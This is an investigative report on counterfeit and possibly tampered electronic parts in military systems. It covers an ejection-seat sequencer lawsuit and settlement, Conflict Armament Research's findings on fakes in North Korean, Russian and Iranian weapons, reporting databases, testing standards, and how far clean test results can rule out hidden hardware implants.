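After the accident, the Air Force sent the sequencer to Teledyne, which was to analyze it and download its memory. By the time the laboratory received the circuit board, Teledyne had removed it from its housing, mounted it on a test fixture and replaced five chips: the three serial memory chips, channel 2's parallel memory chip and the accelerometer. Valerie Schmitz alleges that this destroyed evidence.

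Most of this can be read more innocently. Removing a memory chip is an ordinary way to read its data, and Brauchle's joint letter indicates that the laboratory did this with another sequencer. The laboratory also thanked Teledyne for its cooperation. But an accelerometer doesn't store data, and in the same letter Brauchle asks the Air Force for documents explaining why Teledyne replaced it.

The replacements also make it harder to tell which suspect parts could have contributed to the pilot's death, because any chip that Teledyne installed after the accident played no part in it. Four of the ten suspect parts are memory chips of the kinds that Teledyne replaced, and the court filings don't make clear whether the laboratory had examined the originals or the replacements. The joint letter mentions that the serial memory chips lacked the protective film, as they would if someone had soldered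 them on recently.

The laboratory had both the original accelerometer and its replacement, and suspected both. Either Teledyne was still fitting questionable chips during a death investigation, or the laboratory's warning signs also appear on genuine old stock. Opening the two chips might have shown which explanation was right.

The laboratory also suggested examining more sequencers, which may be the only way to reach a firm answer. L-3 could connect its cockpit display failures to one type of memory chip because dozens of the chips were failing in its own plant, but an ejection seat normally fails once, in a crash. If investigators compared many sequencers with and without the suspect chips, and found more power-on errors in the ones that had them, they would have evidence that doesn't depend on one damaged circuit board.

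According to Valerie Schmitz's complaint, the Air Force tested 60 sequencers past their ten-year life in 2017 and 2018 and found abnormalities in three. Teledyne judged that two of the three would have worked in an ejection, and had not reported on the third by the time her husband died. The complaint doesn't say whether anyone checked the three for counterfeit parts.

### The lawsuits and the 2025 settlement

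In June 2022, Valerie Schmitz sued Lockheed Martin, Collins Aerospace (the maker of the seat, sued as Rockwell Collins) and Teledyne, accusing them of negligence and of misleading the Air Force about the safety of their products. "She wants to know the reason her husband died," Brauchle said, according to Dayton Daily News' *AFRL concerned about alleged ‘counterfeit’ ejection seat parts, federal lawsuit contends*. Efferson's findings are of limited use to her, because federal law bars accident investigators' opinions as evidence in civil cases.

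In January 2022 she also sent the Air Force 29 requests for records. In June its Office of Special Investigations refused all of them, citing an exemption that protects law enforcement proceedings. Brauchle appealed, arguing that there was no sign of such a proceeding. The companies' lawyers had told him they knew of no criminal investigation.

In February 2023 the widow and the companies jointly wrote to the Air Force to ask for the contracts, the laboratory's work on the suspect parts, and the sequencer's current location. In the letter they treated the cause of the crash and the responsibility for it as still in dispute. She filed a second suit in the same court in August 2023 and included the records appeal and the joint letter among the exhibits. Neither suit appears to have led to a ruling on why the seat failed.

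Teledyne's position is clearer in a separate matter. In December 2025 it agreed to pay the government $1,528,832 over 216 sequencer modules that went to the Navy between November 2011 and June 2012. The government alleged that Teledyne had built some of the modules with parallel flash chips from a California broker, Solid Components, because the original manufacturer had stopped making the chips. It called the chips nonconforming, meaning that they did not match the specifications the Navy had approved, but not counterfeit. Teledyne "expressly denies" the allegations, and the Justice Department's *Teledyne Electronic Safety Products Agrees to Pay $1.5M* notes that there has been no determination of liability.

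The serial numbers in the settlement run from 4742 to 5155, so it is not an admission about Schmitz's sequencer, which was number 2538. His was also older, and its ten-year service life ended in February 2019. The settlement does include an allegation that the same company bought the same kind of chip from a broker a few years later, for the same product. This makes it more plausible that a questionable chip could have reached Schmitz's seat, but it doesn't show that one did. The agreement leaves personal injury claims open.

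The settlement also suggests the Air Force may have had a reason to withhold the records. Its Office of Special Investigations and the federal prosecutor's office in South Carolina both took part in the Teledyne case. This is only a possibility, because the Justice Department has not said when that investigation began.

### Could anyone have triggered the failure?

Nothing in the investigation, the laboratory's published findings or the lawsuit suggests that the failure was triggered from outside. Valerie Schmitz accuses the companies of selling a defective product and does not allege sabotage.

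The sequencer's power supply makes outside control very unlikely. Apart from tests, the sequencer has no power until the pilot ejects, when gas from the seat's rocket activates a battery. An outsider could not have sent it a command before then, and would have had only seconds to do so afterward, through a receiver that nobody has described. A tampered program could in principle have made channel 2 fail whenever it was switched on, but the pilot would still have set the timing by pulling the handle, and the other two channels would normally have kept working. The saboteur would also have needed the noise in channel 3, which was a known fault in seats across the fleet.

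The parts are only partly known. They included old transistors, memory chips and an accelerometer, some of them apparently relabeled. Air Force Times named Atmel, Analog Devices and Siliconix as the suppliers, but if the parts are fake, those may be only the names printed on them. Nobody has publicly identified who altered or sold them, or whether the seller knew they were for ejection seats. The motive was most likely profit, as is usual with counterfeits. Nick Martin, who directed the Pentagon's in-house chip supplier, told Military Times that the most common counterfeits are not malicious, although officials at the supplier also worried about cloned chips with hidden access.

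If a bad chip did contribute to the failure, it contributed to the pilot's death. A cockpit screen that goes dark in the factory gets sent back, but an ejection seat's sequencer sits without power for ten years or more and then has to work once, within two seconds. Any hidden damage to a reused chip could go unnoticed until the pilot needed the seat. Close to the ground, a pilot hardly has time to do the sequencer's job by hand.

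## Counterfeit chips in North Korean, Iranian and Russian weapons

The weapons discussed so far were all American, but investigators working in Ukraine have also found counterfeit chips in North Korean, Iranian and Russian missiles and drones. A Chinese saboteur would have little reason to sabotage these countries' weapons, so the finds help show how many fakes to expect in a weapon that nobody is trying to sabotage.

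The main findings, published in September 2026, come from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organization that traces how weapons and their parts reach war zones. According to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026), an article in a Ukrainian defense publication, CAR's staff had examined the debris of 11 North Korean missiles since January 2024, all from the Hwasong-11 series of ballistic missiles, which Russia has been firing at Ukraine. Of the 81 parts CAR traced with the companies whose names were on them, 42 (51.9 percent) were suspected or confirmed counterfeits. The share was about 20 percent for Russian weapons and 16 percent for Iranian ones.

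CAR found suspected or confirmed counterfeits in 33 types of weapon or equipment across the three countries. These include missiles, rocket launchers, drones, jamming equipment, radios and ground radars, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

### How CAR decides that a part is fake

CAR's investigators travel to Ukraine to examine weapons that the Ukrainian authorities have recovered. They record the brand and other markings on each part, then send a trace request to the company whose brand it carries. CAR does this to confirm where the part came from and whose hands it passed through, as it explained in *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022). Since February 2022, CAR has sent more than 1,700 trace requests about parts found in Ukraine, including 147 about the North Korean missiles.

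Sometimes the company replies that it did not make the part. The usual signs are a faulty logo, the wrong font, or a date code from before the company existed. If the company sees clear discrepancies but cannot be certain without examining the part in person, CAR records it as a suspected counterfeit. American test laboratories, by contrast, call a part suspect before its manufacturer gives an opinion.

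The best-documented example is a pair of transistors from a Hwasong-11 that hit Ukraine's Poltava region in December 2024. They carried the name of an American manufacturer. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *북 미사일 부품 절반이 위조품 의심…서방 제재 속 ‘짝퉁’ 조달*, the company told CAR that their shape and the position of their markings were wrong, and that their lot code was not in its records. CAR did not establish who had made the transistors. Like the "Fairchild" transistors in the Navy helicopter's sight, they could be either remarked or cloned.

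These transistors were MOSFETs, used as switches to control the power to different parts of the missile. A bad one could do damage, but like the helicopter's transistors, they are a poor place for a control channel.

The 51.9 percent figure may overstate the share of counterfeits in the missiles. It covers only the 81 parts that companies gave an answer about. The 11 missiles must have contained thousands of foreign parts, since CAR counted more than 290 in the first one alone (*North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components*, 2024). If companies are quicker to answer when they can say a part isn't theirs, counterfeits will make up a larger share of the answers than of the missiles' parts. Militarnyi also reproduced a chart in which 38 of 50 replies (76 percent) pointed to suspected or confirmed counterfeits. The two counts may be compatible, because one reply can cover several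 parts.

CAR's method probably also misses many used chips sold as new, which are common in the American record. If such a chip still has its original markings, the manufacturer will recognize it as its own product. Comparing the figures from Ukraine with American ones therefore can't show whose weapons contain more fakes.

The findings weaken some earlier reporting, including CAR's own. In its 2024 study of the first missile, CAR linked three-quarters of the foreign parts to companies in the United States and reported that many of the parts were less than three years old. Both conclusions relied on brands and date codes, which counterfeiters change. NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption organization, had the same difficulty when it identified the makers of parts in another North Korean missile from their labels. According to Egypt Independent, NAKO researcher Victoria Vyshnivska told CNN that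 some of the parts might be fakes made in China, but "we cannot be 100 percent sure", because companies often didn't reply. One manufacturer did give NAKO evidence that a cheap part was counterfeit.

### Why a company may prefer the answer "fake"

A company whose name is on a chip found in a missile that hit an apartment building has an interest in saying that the chip is counterfeit. If the chip is genuine, people will ask which distributor sold it and whether the company should have known.

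In mid-August 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, near Kyiv. It contained nearly 100 foreign parts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). The newspaper and its partners sent pictures of the parts to the manufacturers. One part was a transistor marked with the name of the German chipmaker Infineon and the date June 2025. An Infineon representative replied that it was most likely counterfeit, according to the Russian outlet The Insider, which reported no reasons for that judgment.

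Infineon may well be right, but a company would be tempted to give this answer about a genuine transistor too, and without a stated discrepancy nobody outside the company can check it. The American manufacturer's reply about the MOSFETs was better evidence because anyone with a genuine part could at least compare the shape and the markings, though the missing lot code has to be taken on trust. Broadcom's answer to an earlier list of parts was even vaguer than Infineon's. It said many of its products are commonly counterfeited, according to 3DTested's *Ukraine finds components from nine Western companies in missiles fired by Russia*, a secondhand account of a Bloomberg report.

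Other companies whose parts were in Russian weapons did not suggest that the parts were counterfeit. STMicroelectronics and Vishay described their compliance with sanctions and did not discuss the parts in the Geran-4. Harting, whose connectors were in a Russian ballistic missile, said that it knew of no sales to Russia and that people can remove connectors from civilian equipment such as computers and reuse them.

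CAR's figures are the best reason to think that self-interest doesn't explain most of the result. A manufacturer has much the same motive to disown a part in a Russian missile as in a North Korean one, so if companies were calling parts fake mainly to avoid embarrassment, the shares for the three countries would probably be closer together. Companies identified 52 percent of the traced parts in North Korean weapons as suspected or confirmed fakes, but only about 20 percent in Russian weapons and 16 percent in Iranian ones. The embarrassment might be worse in North Korea's case, and different companies may have answered, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

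### Sanctions and obsolete parts

A missile factory in North Korea buys chips from brokers because the manufacturer is not allowed to sell to it. Like the American depots in the earlier cases, which needed chips the manufacturer had stopped making, it cannot get a particular part from an authorized source and pays a middleman for whatever arrives.

Sanctioned buyers have less protection against counterfeits than American contractors do. When L-3 became suspicious of the chips in its cockpit displays, it could ask Lattice whether they were genuine. A North Korean factory can hardly ask an American chipmaker, and it can't take the seller to an American court. Because it has to hide its identity, its parts go through companies that exist to obscure the route. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Company Elmak Procures High Priority Items for Russia's War Efforts* describes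 Russian buyers using trading companies and intermediary countries, above all China, to get Western chips. Soha's *Tại sao lệnh trừng phạt chưa ngăn chặn được dòng chảy*, a Vietnamese summary of a NAKO report, says some of the intermediary firms last only a few months, long enough for one or two large deals. It also mentions Russian engineers using chips from household appliances.

CAR links the fakes to sanctions because the restrictions make it harder for the three countries to buy parts directly and push them toward alternative, sometimes illegal, markets, according to *Понад половина деталей у ракетах КНДР виявилася підробкою* in the Ukrainian magazine Focus. *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (Sokolin, 2026) drew the same conclusion about North Korea's access to original components. In *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons*,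 Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vlasiuk, described Russia's need to turn to lower-quality parts or counterfeits as a less obvious benefit of sanctions. Vlasiuk has an interest in defending sanctions, but the mechanism is plausible and is what one would expect from the American cases.

The figures fit this explanation only roughly. North Korea is the most isolated of the three countries and has the highest share of fakes. But Iran has been under heavy sanctions for much longer than Russia and has a slightly lower share, 16 percent against 20. Iranian buyers may have had time to find better suppliers, or the difference may not be meaningful in samples like these. Russia also still gets genuine parts despite sanctions. Vlasiuk said that some of the American-branded parts in Shahed drones are counterfeit but that most are genuine, according to Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within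 Months of Production*.

K2Tech's laboratory tests of spare parts for computer equipment on Russia's civilian market found that 18.2 percent were fake. CAR, using a completely different method, found a share of about 20 percent in Russian weapons. The similar figures could be a coincidence, but they are also what one would expect if Russian weapons factories bought from the same market as civilians.

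### What this adds to the American cases

A trade that sells bad chips to anyone who can't buy good ones explains the counterfeits in both American weapons and North Korean missiles. A Chinese plan to disable American weapons would not explain those in the North Korean missiles, because Beijing has no evident reason to sabotage weapons that its neighbor makes and Russia fires. CAR also describes counterfeit electronics as a problem of the whole industry, not just North Korea.

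This makes the discovery of a fake in an American radar much less suspicious. If half the traceable parts in a Hwasong-11 can be fake with no known saboteur involved, a saboteur isn't needed to explain a few hundred fakes in American cockpit displays. Someone could still have used the counterfeit trade to plant something in an American weapon. There is also no published evidence that the same workshops supplied both North Korea and American brokers.

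Ukraine and its allies have a motive to sabotage North Korean missiles with doctored chips, and North Korea is an attractive target because it buys through anonymous middlemen and cannot complain to the manufacturer. The fakes that CAR described don't look like sabotage, since an intelligence service that wanted a chip to pass inspection could presumably avoid marking it with a date from before the manufacturer was founded. This reasoning applies only to fakes crude enough to recognize from their markings.

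### Whether the fakes made the missiles fail

Nobody has published evidence that counterfeit parts made any of these weapons less accurate or more likely to fail.

Several news reports come close to blaming counterfeit parts for weapon failures. Militarnyi wrote that uncertified parts directly affect reliability and accuracy and help explain why so many North Korean missiles went off course in early 2024. Focus more cautiously called them one possible factor. According to UNIAN, CAR said only that counterfeits may indicate problems with a weapon's performance and reliability.

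Ukrainian officials said in early 2024 that at least half of the missiles exploded in the air before reaching their targets, according to Antena 3's *Coreea de Nord i-a dat lui Putin rachete balistice*, a Romanian report. But the same report covers a Ukrainian defense ministry study that gives reasons other than counterfeit chips. The ministry's engineers found outdated production methods and soldering of a quality they associated with 50 years ago. A poor solder joint can break under vibration just as a damaged chip can, and the result would look the same from the ground. The engineers also found civilian chips from leading brands, and even a genuine civilian chip may not survive conditions inside a ballistic missile.

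The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026) reports that the missiles performed poorly until Russian technical upgrades improved their accuracy and reduced failures in flight. It does not mention better chips. The details are not public, but if the upgrades changed the guidance or assembly and left the counterfeit chips in place, the counterfeits were not the main problem.

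Settling the matter would require comparing missiles that broke up in flight with missiles that reached their targets to see which group contained more fakes. Eleven missiles are too few for that, particularly because CAR cannot classify a part until a company responds.

### Looking for origin

The main purpose of this work on debris is to find out who is selling parts to these countries and stop them. Ukrainian military intelligence had identified 5,816 foreign components in 202 Russian weapons systems by August 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Foreign technology is killing Ukrainians* (2026). Ukraine's prosecutors told the Kyiv Independent and its partners that the total for all the Russian weapons examined was more than 16,000, The Insider reported. The Ukrainian government collects serial numbers and passes them to partner countries, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Has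 Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers* (2026).

Russia has adapted to efforts to trace these parts. Vlasiuk wrote that the deliberate destruction of markings had become more noticeable over the past year. Counterfeiters also start by sanding the name off a chip, but here the aim is to hide the supplier. If a part has no markings, CAR can't trace it or ask the manufacturer whether it is genuine.

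CAR's checks would not detect a malicious implant. CAR asks a company whether it made a part, and the company compares the markings and package with its records. If somebody had altered the circuit inside a correctly marked chip, the company would most likely recognize the chip as its own, and CAR would count it as genuine. So the lack of reported implants in these 33 types of equipment is very weak evidence that there are none.

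Ukrainian engineers may have searched Russian missiles for hidden switches more thoroughly than the published studies suggest, since finding one would be very useful to them. If they had found one, they would have good reason to keep it secret.

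## What the reporting record can and cannot rule out

Conflict Armament Research asked companies about the markings on parts, which works well for finding false markings but poorly for finding implants. Many of the checks on American parts have the same weakness. Nobody has publicly reported an implant in any of the counterfeit parts described so far. How strongly this suggests that there are none depends on which parts people examine, why they examine them, and whether their tests would detect an implant.

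### Who reports bad parts

The company ERAI collects reports of bad electronic parts from around the world and warns other buyers about them. In ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*, Akhoundov counted 748 parts for the year. ERAI classed 68.84 percent of them, about 515, as suspect counterfeits. It classed the rest only as "nonconforming", in many cases because the reporter had run just an electrical test.

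The total fell 29.1 percent from 2024, when ERAI recorded 1,055 parts. But 248 of those were fan assemblies that the US government reported in a single batch, according to Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report*. They may have come from the case of Steve Kim, who sold counterfeit fans to the Defense Logistics Agency, although Akhoundov doesn't name the seller. Without the fans, the drop was 7.4 percent. The total is a poor measure of how many fakes are in circulation, because one customer's batch can make up nearly a quarter of it.

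Programmable logic chips were the most reported type in 2025, at more than 15 percent of the total, and Xilinx was the most reported brand. Counterfeiters have an ordinary reason to prefer these chips, since some are expensive and old ones are hard to replace. The pattern still deserves some attention because Wagner had named programmable chips as the most likely place for a trojan, but Akhoundov doesn't mention implants in these chips or any others.

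Independent distributors supplied 48.26 percent of ERAI's 2025 reports, test laboratories 32.17 percent, and the original chipmakers 4.02 percent. More than 61 percent of the reports came from outside the United States. ERAI's figures therefore mostly reflect what brokers and laboratories catch on the open market. Nobody can calculate a rate from them, because ERAI doesn't publish how many parts its reporters examined and found genuine.

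### The Commerce Department survey and GIDEP

The closest thing to a proper survey is much older. In 2007 the Navy's aviation command suspected that fakes were making its weapons less reliable, and it asked the Commerce Department to investigate. For its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2010), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security collected answers from 387 companies and military organizations. They reported 3,868 counterfeit incidents for 2005 and an estimated 9,356 for 2008. An incident could involve one part or a thousand. The bureau's definition of a counterfeit was also broader than the industry's, since it included any part that did not conform to the original maker's design or performance standards. The bureau thought that better testing and record-keeping might explain some of the rise.

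Chipmakers reported 8,644 of the 2008 incidents, about 92 percent, and they were reporting fake versions of their products that they had learned were on the market. Most of those fakes had no known connection with a weapon. *Addressing Counterfeit Parts in the DoD Supply Chain* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2014) mistakenly presents the incident totals as the number of counterfeit parts in military electronic systems. Wagner attributes the chipmakers' approximate totals and the overall totals to different surveys, although both appear to come from the same one.

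Neither the Commerce survey nor ERAI's figures support Wagner's claim that the vast majority of counterfeits imitate parts still in production. In the survey, 57 percent of the 2008 incidents involved such counterfeits. In ERAI's 2025 figures, 36.15 percent of the parts were still in production and 60.02 percent were obsolete. The trade may have changed in those 17 years, but the difference may also come from who did the reporting. Chipmakers mostly hear about fakes of products they still sell, while brokers do much of their business in parts that are no longer made.

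Companies seldom told the government about the counterfeits they found. In 2008, they reported 270 incidents to the authorities, about 3 percent of the total. Many did not know whom to tell, but 37 companies that had found counterfeits did know and still told nobody. Of the 14 military organizations that had come across counterfeits, only one filed an incident report from 2005 to 2008.

The military's own channel for such reports is the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which agencies and contractors warn each other about bad parts. According to *Dangerous Fakes*, contractors reported 115 counterfeit incidents in the six years before October 2008. BAE Systems alone reported 45 in three years, far more than its rivals. Industry executives thought this reflected either BAE's candor or its eagerness to buy cheap Chinese chips, and the count is not enough to tell which.

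GIDEP received only 271 reports in 2009 and 2010 combined, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. When the committee's staff asked contractors and test companies directly, the companies reported about 1,800 cases for the same two years. Even if every GIDEP report had matched one of those cases, about 85 percent of the cases would have been missing from GIDEP.

How companies discovered the fakes matters more for the question of implants than how many they reported. In the Commerce survey, companies most often discovered counterfeits in 2008 when a customer returned a part as defective or somebody noticed it performing badly. They found 2,377 that way and 776 through testing. Officials at the Defense Logistics Agency said they mostly learned of counterfeits after a part had failed in equipment. An implant that leaves the chip working normally until somebody triggers it would not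 be discovered this way.

### Where the "15 percent" comes from

Articles about counterfeit parts often say that 15 percent of the Pentagon's spare parts are fake. The usual source is Brian Toohey of the Semiconductor Industry Association, who told senators that "experts have estimated" that as many as 15 percent of all the spare and replacement parts the Pentagon buys are counterfeit (transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, 2011). He did not name the experts or explain how they had reached the number.

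The likely source of Toohey's number is a single engineer, Robert Ernst, who led the Navy aviation command's research on counterfeit parts. Three years earlier, Ernst had told BusinessWeek that as many as 15 percent of the spare and replacement *microchips* the Pentagon buys are counterfeit. The article gave no data behind the estimate, and it also quoted Ernst as saying, "We don't know how big the counterfeit problem is." Toohey may have had someone else in mind, but the number and much of the wording are the same.

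The claim grew as people repeated it. Ernst was talking about microchips, while Toohey was talking about all parts. Wagner, citing Toohey, dropped the words "as many as" and wrote that an estimated 15 percent of parts are counterfeit.

Brigadier General Patricia McQuistion, who commanded the supply center in Ohio that buys much of the Pentagon's electronics, told BusinessWeek that less than a quarter of one percent of what her center bought was "compromised". That is less than one-sixtieth of Ernst's upper figure. She had an obvious interest in a low number, and her officials said that the center did not inspect brokers or check their backgrounds.

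A rough calculation makes 15 percent look high. BusinessWeek reported that the Pentagon spent about $3.5 billion a year on spare chips, and 15 percent of that is $525 million. VisionTech took in about $15.9 million from counterfeit chips over three years, from all its customers. It would take about a hundred companies of VisionTech's size, selling only to the Pentagon, to reach $525 million a year. That is possible, since more than 650 companies supplied the parts in the Senate's cases, but most brokers were probably much smaller than VisionTech. Fakes may be cheaper than the average spare chip, in which case they could make up a larger share of the chips than of the spending.

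Ernst and McQuistion estimated how many parts were fake or bad, but not how many had an implant, so which estimate is more accurate matters little to the question of outside control.

### What the routine tests look for

Most laboratories test suspect parts much as SMT tested GAO's purchases. *SAE AS6171/2A*, from the engineering standards organization SAE International, sets out the external checks. The table lists these and the usual checks on the package's contents, including the silicon itself (the die).

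| Test | What it looks for | Would it notice an altered circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection, weighing, measuring | Sanding marks, bent or replated pins, the wrong size or weight | No, if the package is right |
| Solvents | Fresh ink or coating over old markings | No |
| X-ray | Missing silicon, silicon of the wrong size, wiring that differs between chips | Only if the change affects the size or the wiring |
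| Opening the package | The maker's name, part number and revision on the die, and differences between samples | Probably, if it is a different chip. Probably not, if someone added a little circuitry to the right one |
| Electrical tests | Whether the chip does its job within its limits | Only if the test sets off the implant or the implant disturbs normal operation |

The first two tests check the outside of the chip for signs of fakery. They work well against recyclers, who have to change the outside. Someone who altered the circuit at the factory would not need to sand anything, and the markings would be genuine, so the chip would pass both tests.

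Laboratories already miss overproduced chips, which Wagner notes are extremely hard to identify because they look genuine even under X-ray. If one fails, the owner may assume that a good part failed at random. A chip that its own factory had altered would be about as hard to recognize.

Even the external tests become less reliable over time, because counterfeiters learn what inspectors look for. Thomas Sharpe of SMT Corporation told the senators that his company had found counterfeiters using a new coating that acetone, the usual solvent, does not dissolve. It had also found techniques for removing the old markings without a new coating and for restoring the tops of ceramic chips. Vivek Kamath, who ran Raytheon's supply chain, said that by the time his company worked out how to test for a type of counterfeit, the counterfeiters had found a way around the test.

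Of the suspect counterfeits that ERAI recorded in 2025, 24 percent had passed electrical tests, 12 percent had failed them, and 64 percent had no recorded result. Two-thirds of the parts with a result had therefore passed. Akhoundov thinks the true share is higher, because companies often leave out successful results when they report a part. The parts that passed were suspected for other reasons, and a buyer who relied on electrical testing alone would have accepted them.

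A chip containing an implant with a trigger would also be expected to pass an electrical test. Suppose, for illustration, that the implant acts only when the chip receives one particular 32-bit number. There are about 4.3 billion such numbers, so a test that feeds the chip a million random ones has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of hitting the right one. A longer trigger would make the chance much smaller.

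Wagner writes that hardware trojans are much harder to detect than malicious software and may be impossible to fix with an update. He also cites researchers who showed how someone could use "backdoors" in supposedly secure programmable chips to insert them. To find a trojan inserted this way, an examiner would have to check the chip's settings as well as its silicon. Most suspect parts never get an examination as deep as the one F-Secure gave its two Cisco switches.

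### The rules on testing and reporting

The current American rules grew out of the Senate inquiry. Section 818 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2012 made contractors responsible for detecting and avoiding counterfeit electronic parts. According to Gansler and colleagues, contractors must buy "whenever possible" from the original manufacturer, its authorized dealers or a "trusted supplier", and must report counterfeits through GIDEP or another designated system. The following year Congress relaxed the rule on costs, allowing contractors to seek reimbursement for replacing counterfeits if they have an approved system for detecting and avoiding them.

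The Pentagon turned these duties into contract rules in May 2014 by amending DFARS, its purchasing rulebook. According to Wagner, the amendment asks contractors to:

- train their staff, and keep track of where each part has been;
- inspect and test parts against set criteria;
- quarantine and report suspect parts;
- pass the same requirements down to their suppliers.

Gansler and colleagues criticized the draft because it left each company to design its own detection system. It also exempted smaller firms not subject to the government's cost accounting standards, although small suppliers and brokers sell most of the suspect parts. Large contractors can still impose the requirements on smaller firms by contract.

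SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) sets out the detailed testing procedures. It covers parts that a buyer cannot trace to the original manufacturer, has bought from a broker, or has some other known reason to worry about. This scope makes sense for recycled chips, because they come through brokers. A chip with an implant added at the design house or the factory would arrive through an authorized dealer with perfect paperwork, and the standard would not require anyone to test it.

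SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) includes a method for choosing tests. For all but the most critical parts, a laboratory can use it to pick the sequence of tests that covers the most counterfeit defects for the time and money available. SAE International notes that the method "does not address the effectiveness of detecting tampered type devices." A laboratory that follows the method therefore has no reason to pay for a test that only detects tampering.

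SAE International has updated AS6171 this year. CALCE, an engineering center at the University of Maryland, held talks on the updates in June, according to its *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026). CALCE's account doesn't describe the changes, so it is unclear whether they cover tampered devices. In February, SAE International (2026) published a broader standard on counterfeit materiel, which requires or advises users to control suspect items and report them to other potential users and the authorities.

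The reporting rules cover more than the testing rules do. The DFARS definition of a counterfeit includes a part altered without authorization and passed off as authentic, so a contractor who found an implant in a chip sold as genuine would probably have to report it. But the usual tests are not designed to find implants.

### How much a clean record proves

How much one can conclude from finding nothing depends on the quality of the test, as a simple calculation shows. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has published the real ones.

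Suppose a share *p* of a large stock of chips contains an implant. An examiner tests *n* chips chosen at random, and the test finds an implant with probability *s* if the chip has one. The chance of finding an implant in any one chip is then *p* × *s*, and the chance that the examiner finds no implant in any of the *n* chips is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p*, the share of chips with implants, is the value at which a completely clean result would have a 5 percent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − *ps*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *ps* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The bound on *p* is therefore about 3/(*n* × *s*).

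If 1,000 chips test clean and the test finds 90 percent of implants, the upper bound on the share of doctored chips is 3/900, or 0.33 percent. If the test finds only 5 percent of implants, the bound is 3/50, or 6 percent. A stock of 100,000 chips could contain up to about 330 doctored chips under the first bound and about 6,000 under the second. If the test finds only 0.3 percent of implants, the bound rises to about 100 percent, and the 1,000 clean results rule out nothing.

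The tests in the first two rows of the table are close to that last case when the altered chip has a correct package, so thousands of clean results from visual inspection and solvents would add almost nothing. Clean results from a much smaller number of chips, opened and compared in detail with a known good design, would be useful, but a very small number would not be enough, however good the examination. For two devices, the number of switches F-Secure examined, the approximation is inaccurate, and the exact bound at *s* = 0.9 is about 86 percent.

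The calculation also assumes that the chips are a random sample, which in practice they never are. Parts enter the reporting record because they failed, looked wrong or came from a doubtful seller, so a bound calculated from them would apply only to parts of that kind. It would not cover chips that work well and look right, because nobody had a reason to examine them. Any chips made by a competent saboteur would be in this unexamined group.

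Testing many chips from the same lot can make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the 1,000 chips are 20 from each of 50 lots, and a saboteur alters either every chip in a lot or none. The examiner has effectively tested only 50 items, so even if a perfect test finds no altered chips, the upper bound on the share of altered lots is about 6 percent.

A targeted operation is harder still to exclude because it needs so few parts. If ten chips among 100,000 were doctored, all meant for one type of radar, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including even one of them. To lower the bound to ten in 100,000 with the good test, the examiner would have to open about 33,000 chips, a third of the stock, and find them all clean. Opening a chip also destroys it. It makes much more sense to examine the few chips in the places where an implant would do the most harm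 than to estimate an average for the whole stock.

A saboteur who sells through brokers would have to release a lot of doctored chips to be fairly sure of reaching a particular radar, which makes it more likely that somebody will open one. He could rely on a few chips only if he controlled where they went. The reporting record is therefore better evidence against a large, careless campaign through the Shenzhen markets than against a small operation by someone with access to a particular supplier.

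### What classified findings could change

A government that found an implant in one of its weapons would have good reasons to keep quiet. An announcement would alert the implant's makers, who might switch to something harder to find. It would be more likely to report the implant to a counterintelligence agency than to GIDEP or ERAI. These databases would therefore look much the same whether there had been no cases or a handful of secret ones.

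One confirmed secret case of a malicious implant would change the argument considerably. It would show that someone had been both able and willing to plant one, which the public evidence on counterfeits doesn't show. It would be much weaker evidence of how common such implants are. If the implant was in a relabeled chip from a broker, the counterfeit trade has served as a route for sabotage, but if it was in a genuine chip from an authorized dealer, buying only from authorized dealers would not protect against it.

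Secret results could also be evidence that implants are rare. If an agency had opened 10,000 chips from brokers, examined them with a test that finds 90 percent of implants, and found none, the upper bound on the share of such chips with implants would be about 0.03 percent. The agency would have little reason to publish this, because doing so would reveal which chips it examines and how closely.

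Two pieces of evidence hint at what officials knew in private. In 2008 slides on fake Cisco equipment that it did not intend to publish, the FBI called the motive for the trade an "intelligence gap", which it would hardly have done if it had already found a back door. General O'Reilly presumably saw classified reports about his interceptors, and in 2011 he still considered reduced reliability the main threat from counterfeits. This evidence is weak because officials can keep secrets. It is also old, and the public has seen nothing comparable about what investigators have found since.

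## Whether a faulty part can serve as a means of control

Existing reports do not rule out a few well-made, undetected implants, but this does not mean that counterfeits already give someone control of a weapon. For the main cases, the table answers the five questions that distinguish a faulty part from a hidden means of control. "No way found" in the last column means that investigators described no way for an outsider to take control, not that they proved none existed.

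| Case | What the part was | Who altered it, and why | Did the seller know where it would go? | What its failure did or could have done | Could an outsider have chosen when it acted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-27J and C-130J displays | Memory chips with a false surface, marked Samsung | Unknown, but the 18 good samples point to fraud | No sign of it | One failed in service and many in the factory. A screen could have gone blank in flight | No way found |
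| P-8A ice detector | Used Xilinx programmable chips | Unknown, probably for resale | No sign of it | A module failed on the ground. A crew could have missed a warning of ice | No way found |
| SH-60B sight | Transistors that Fairchild disowned | Unknown | Almost certainly not | No failure reported. The helicopter could have lost its Hellfire missions against ships | Very unlikely, judging by the route and the type of part |
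| THAAD interceptor | Used read-only memory chips | Unknown, probably for resale | Unknown | No failure reported. The interceptor would probably have failed | No way found |
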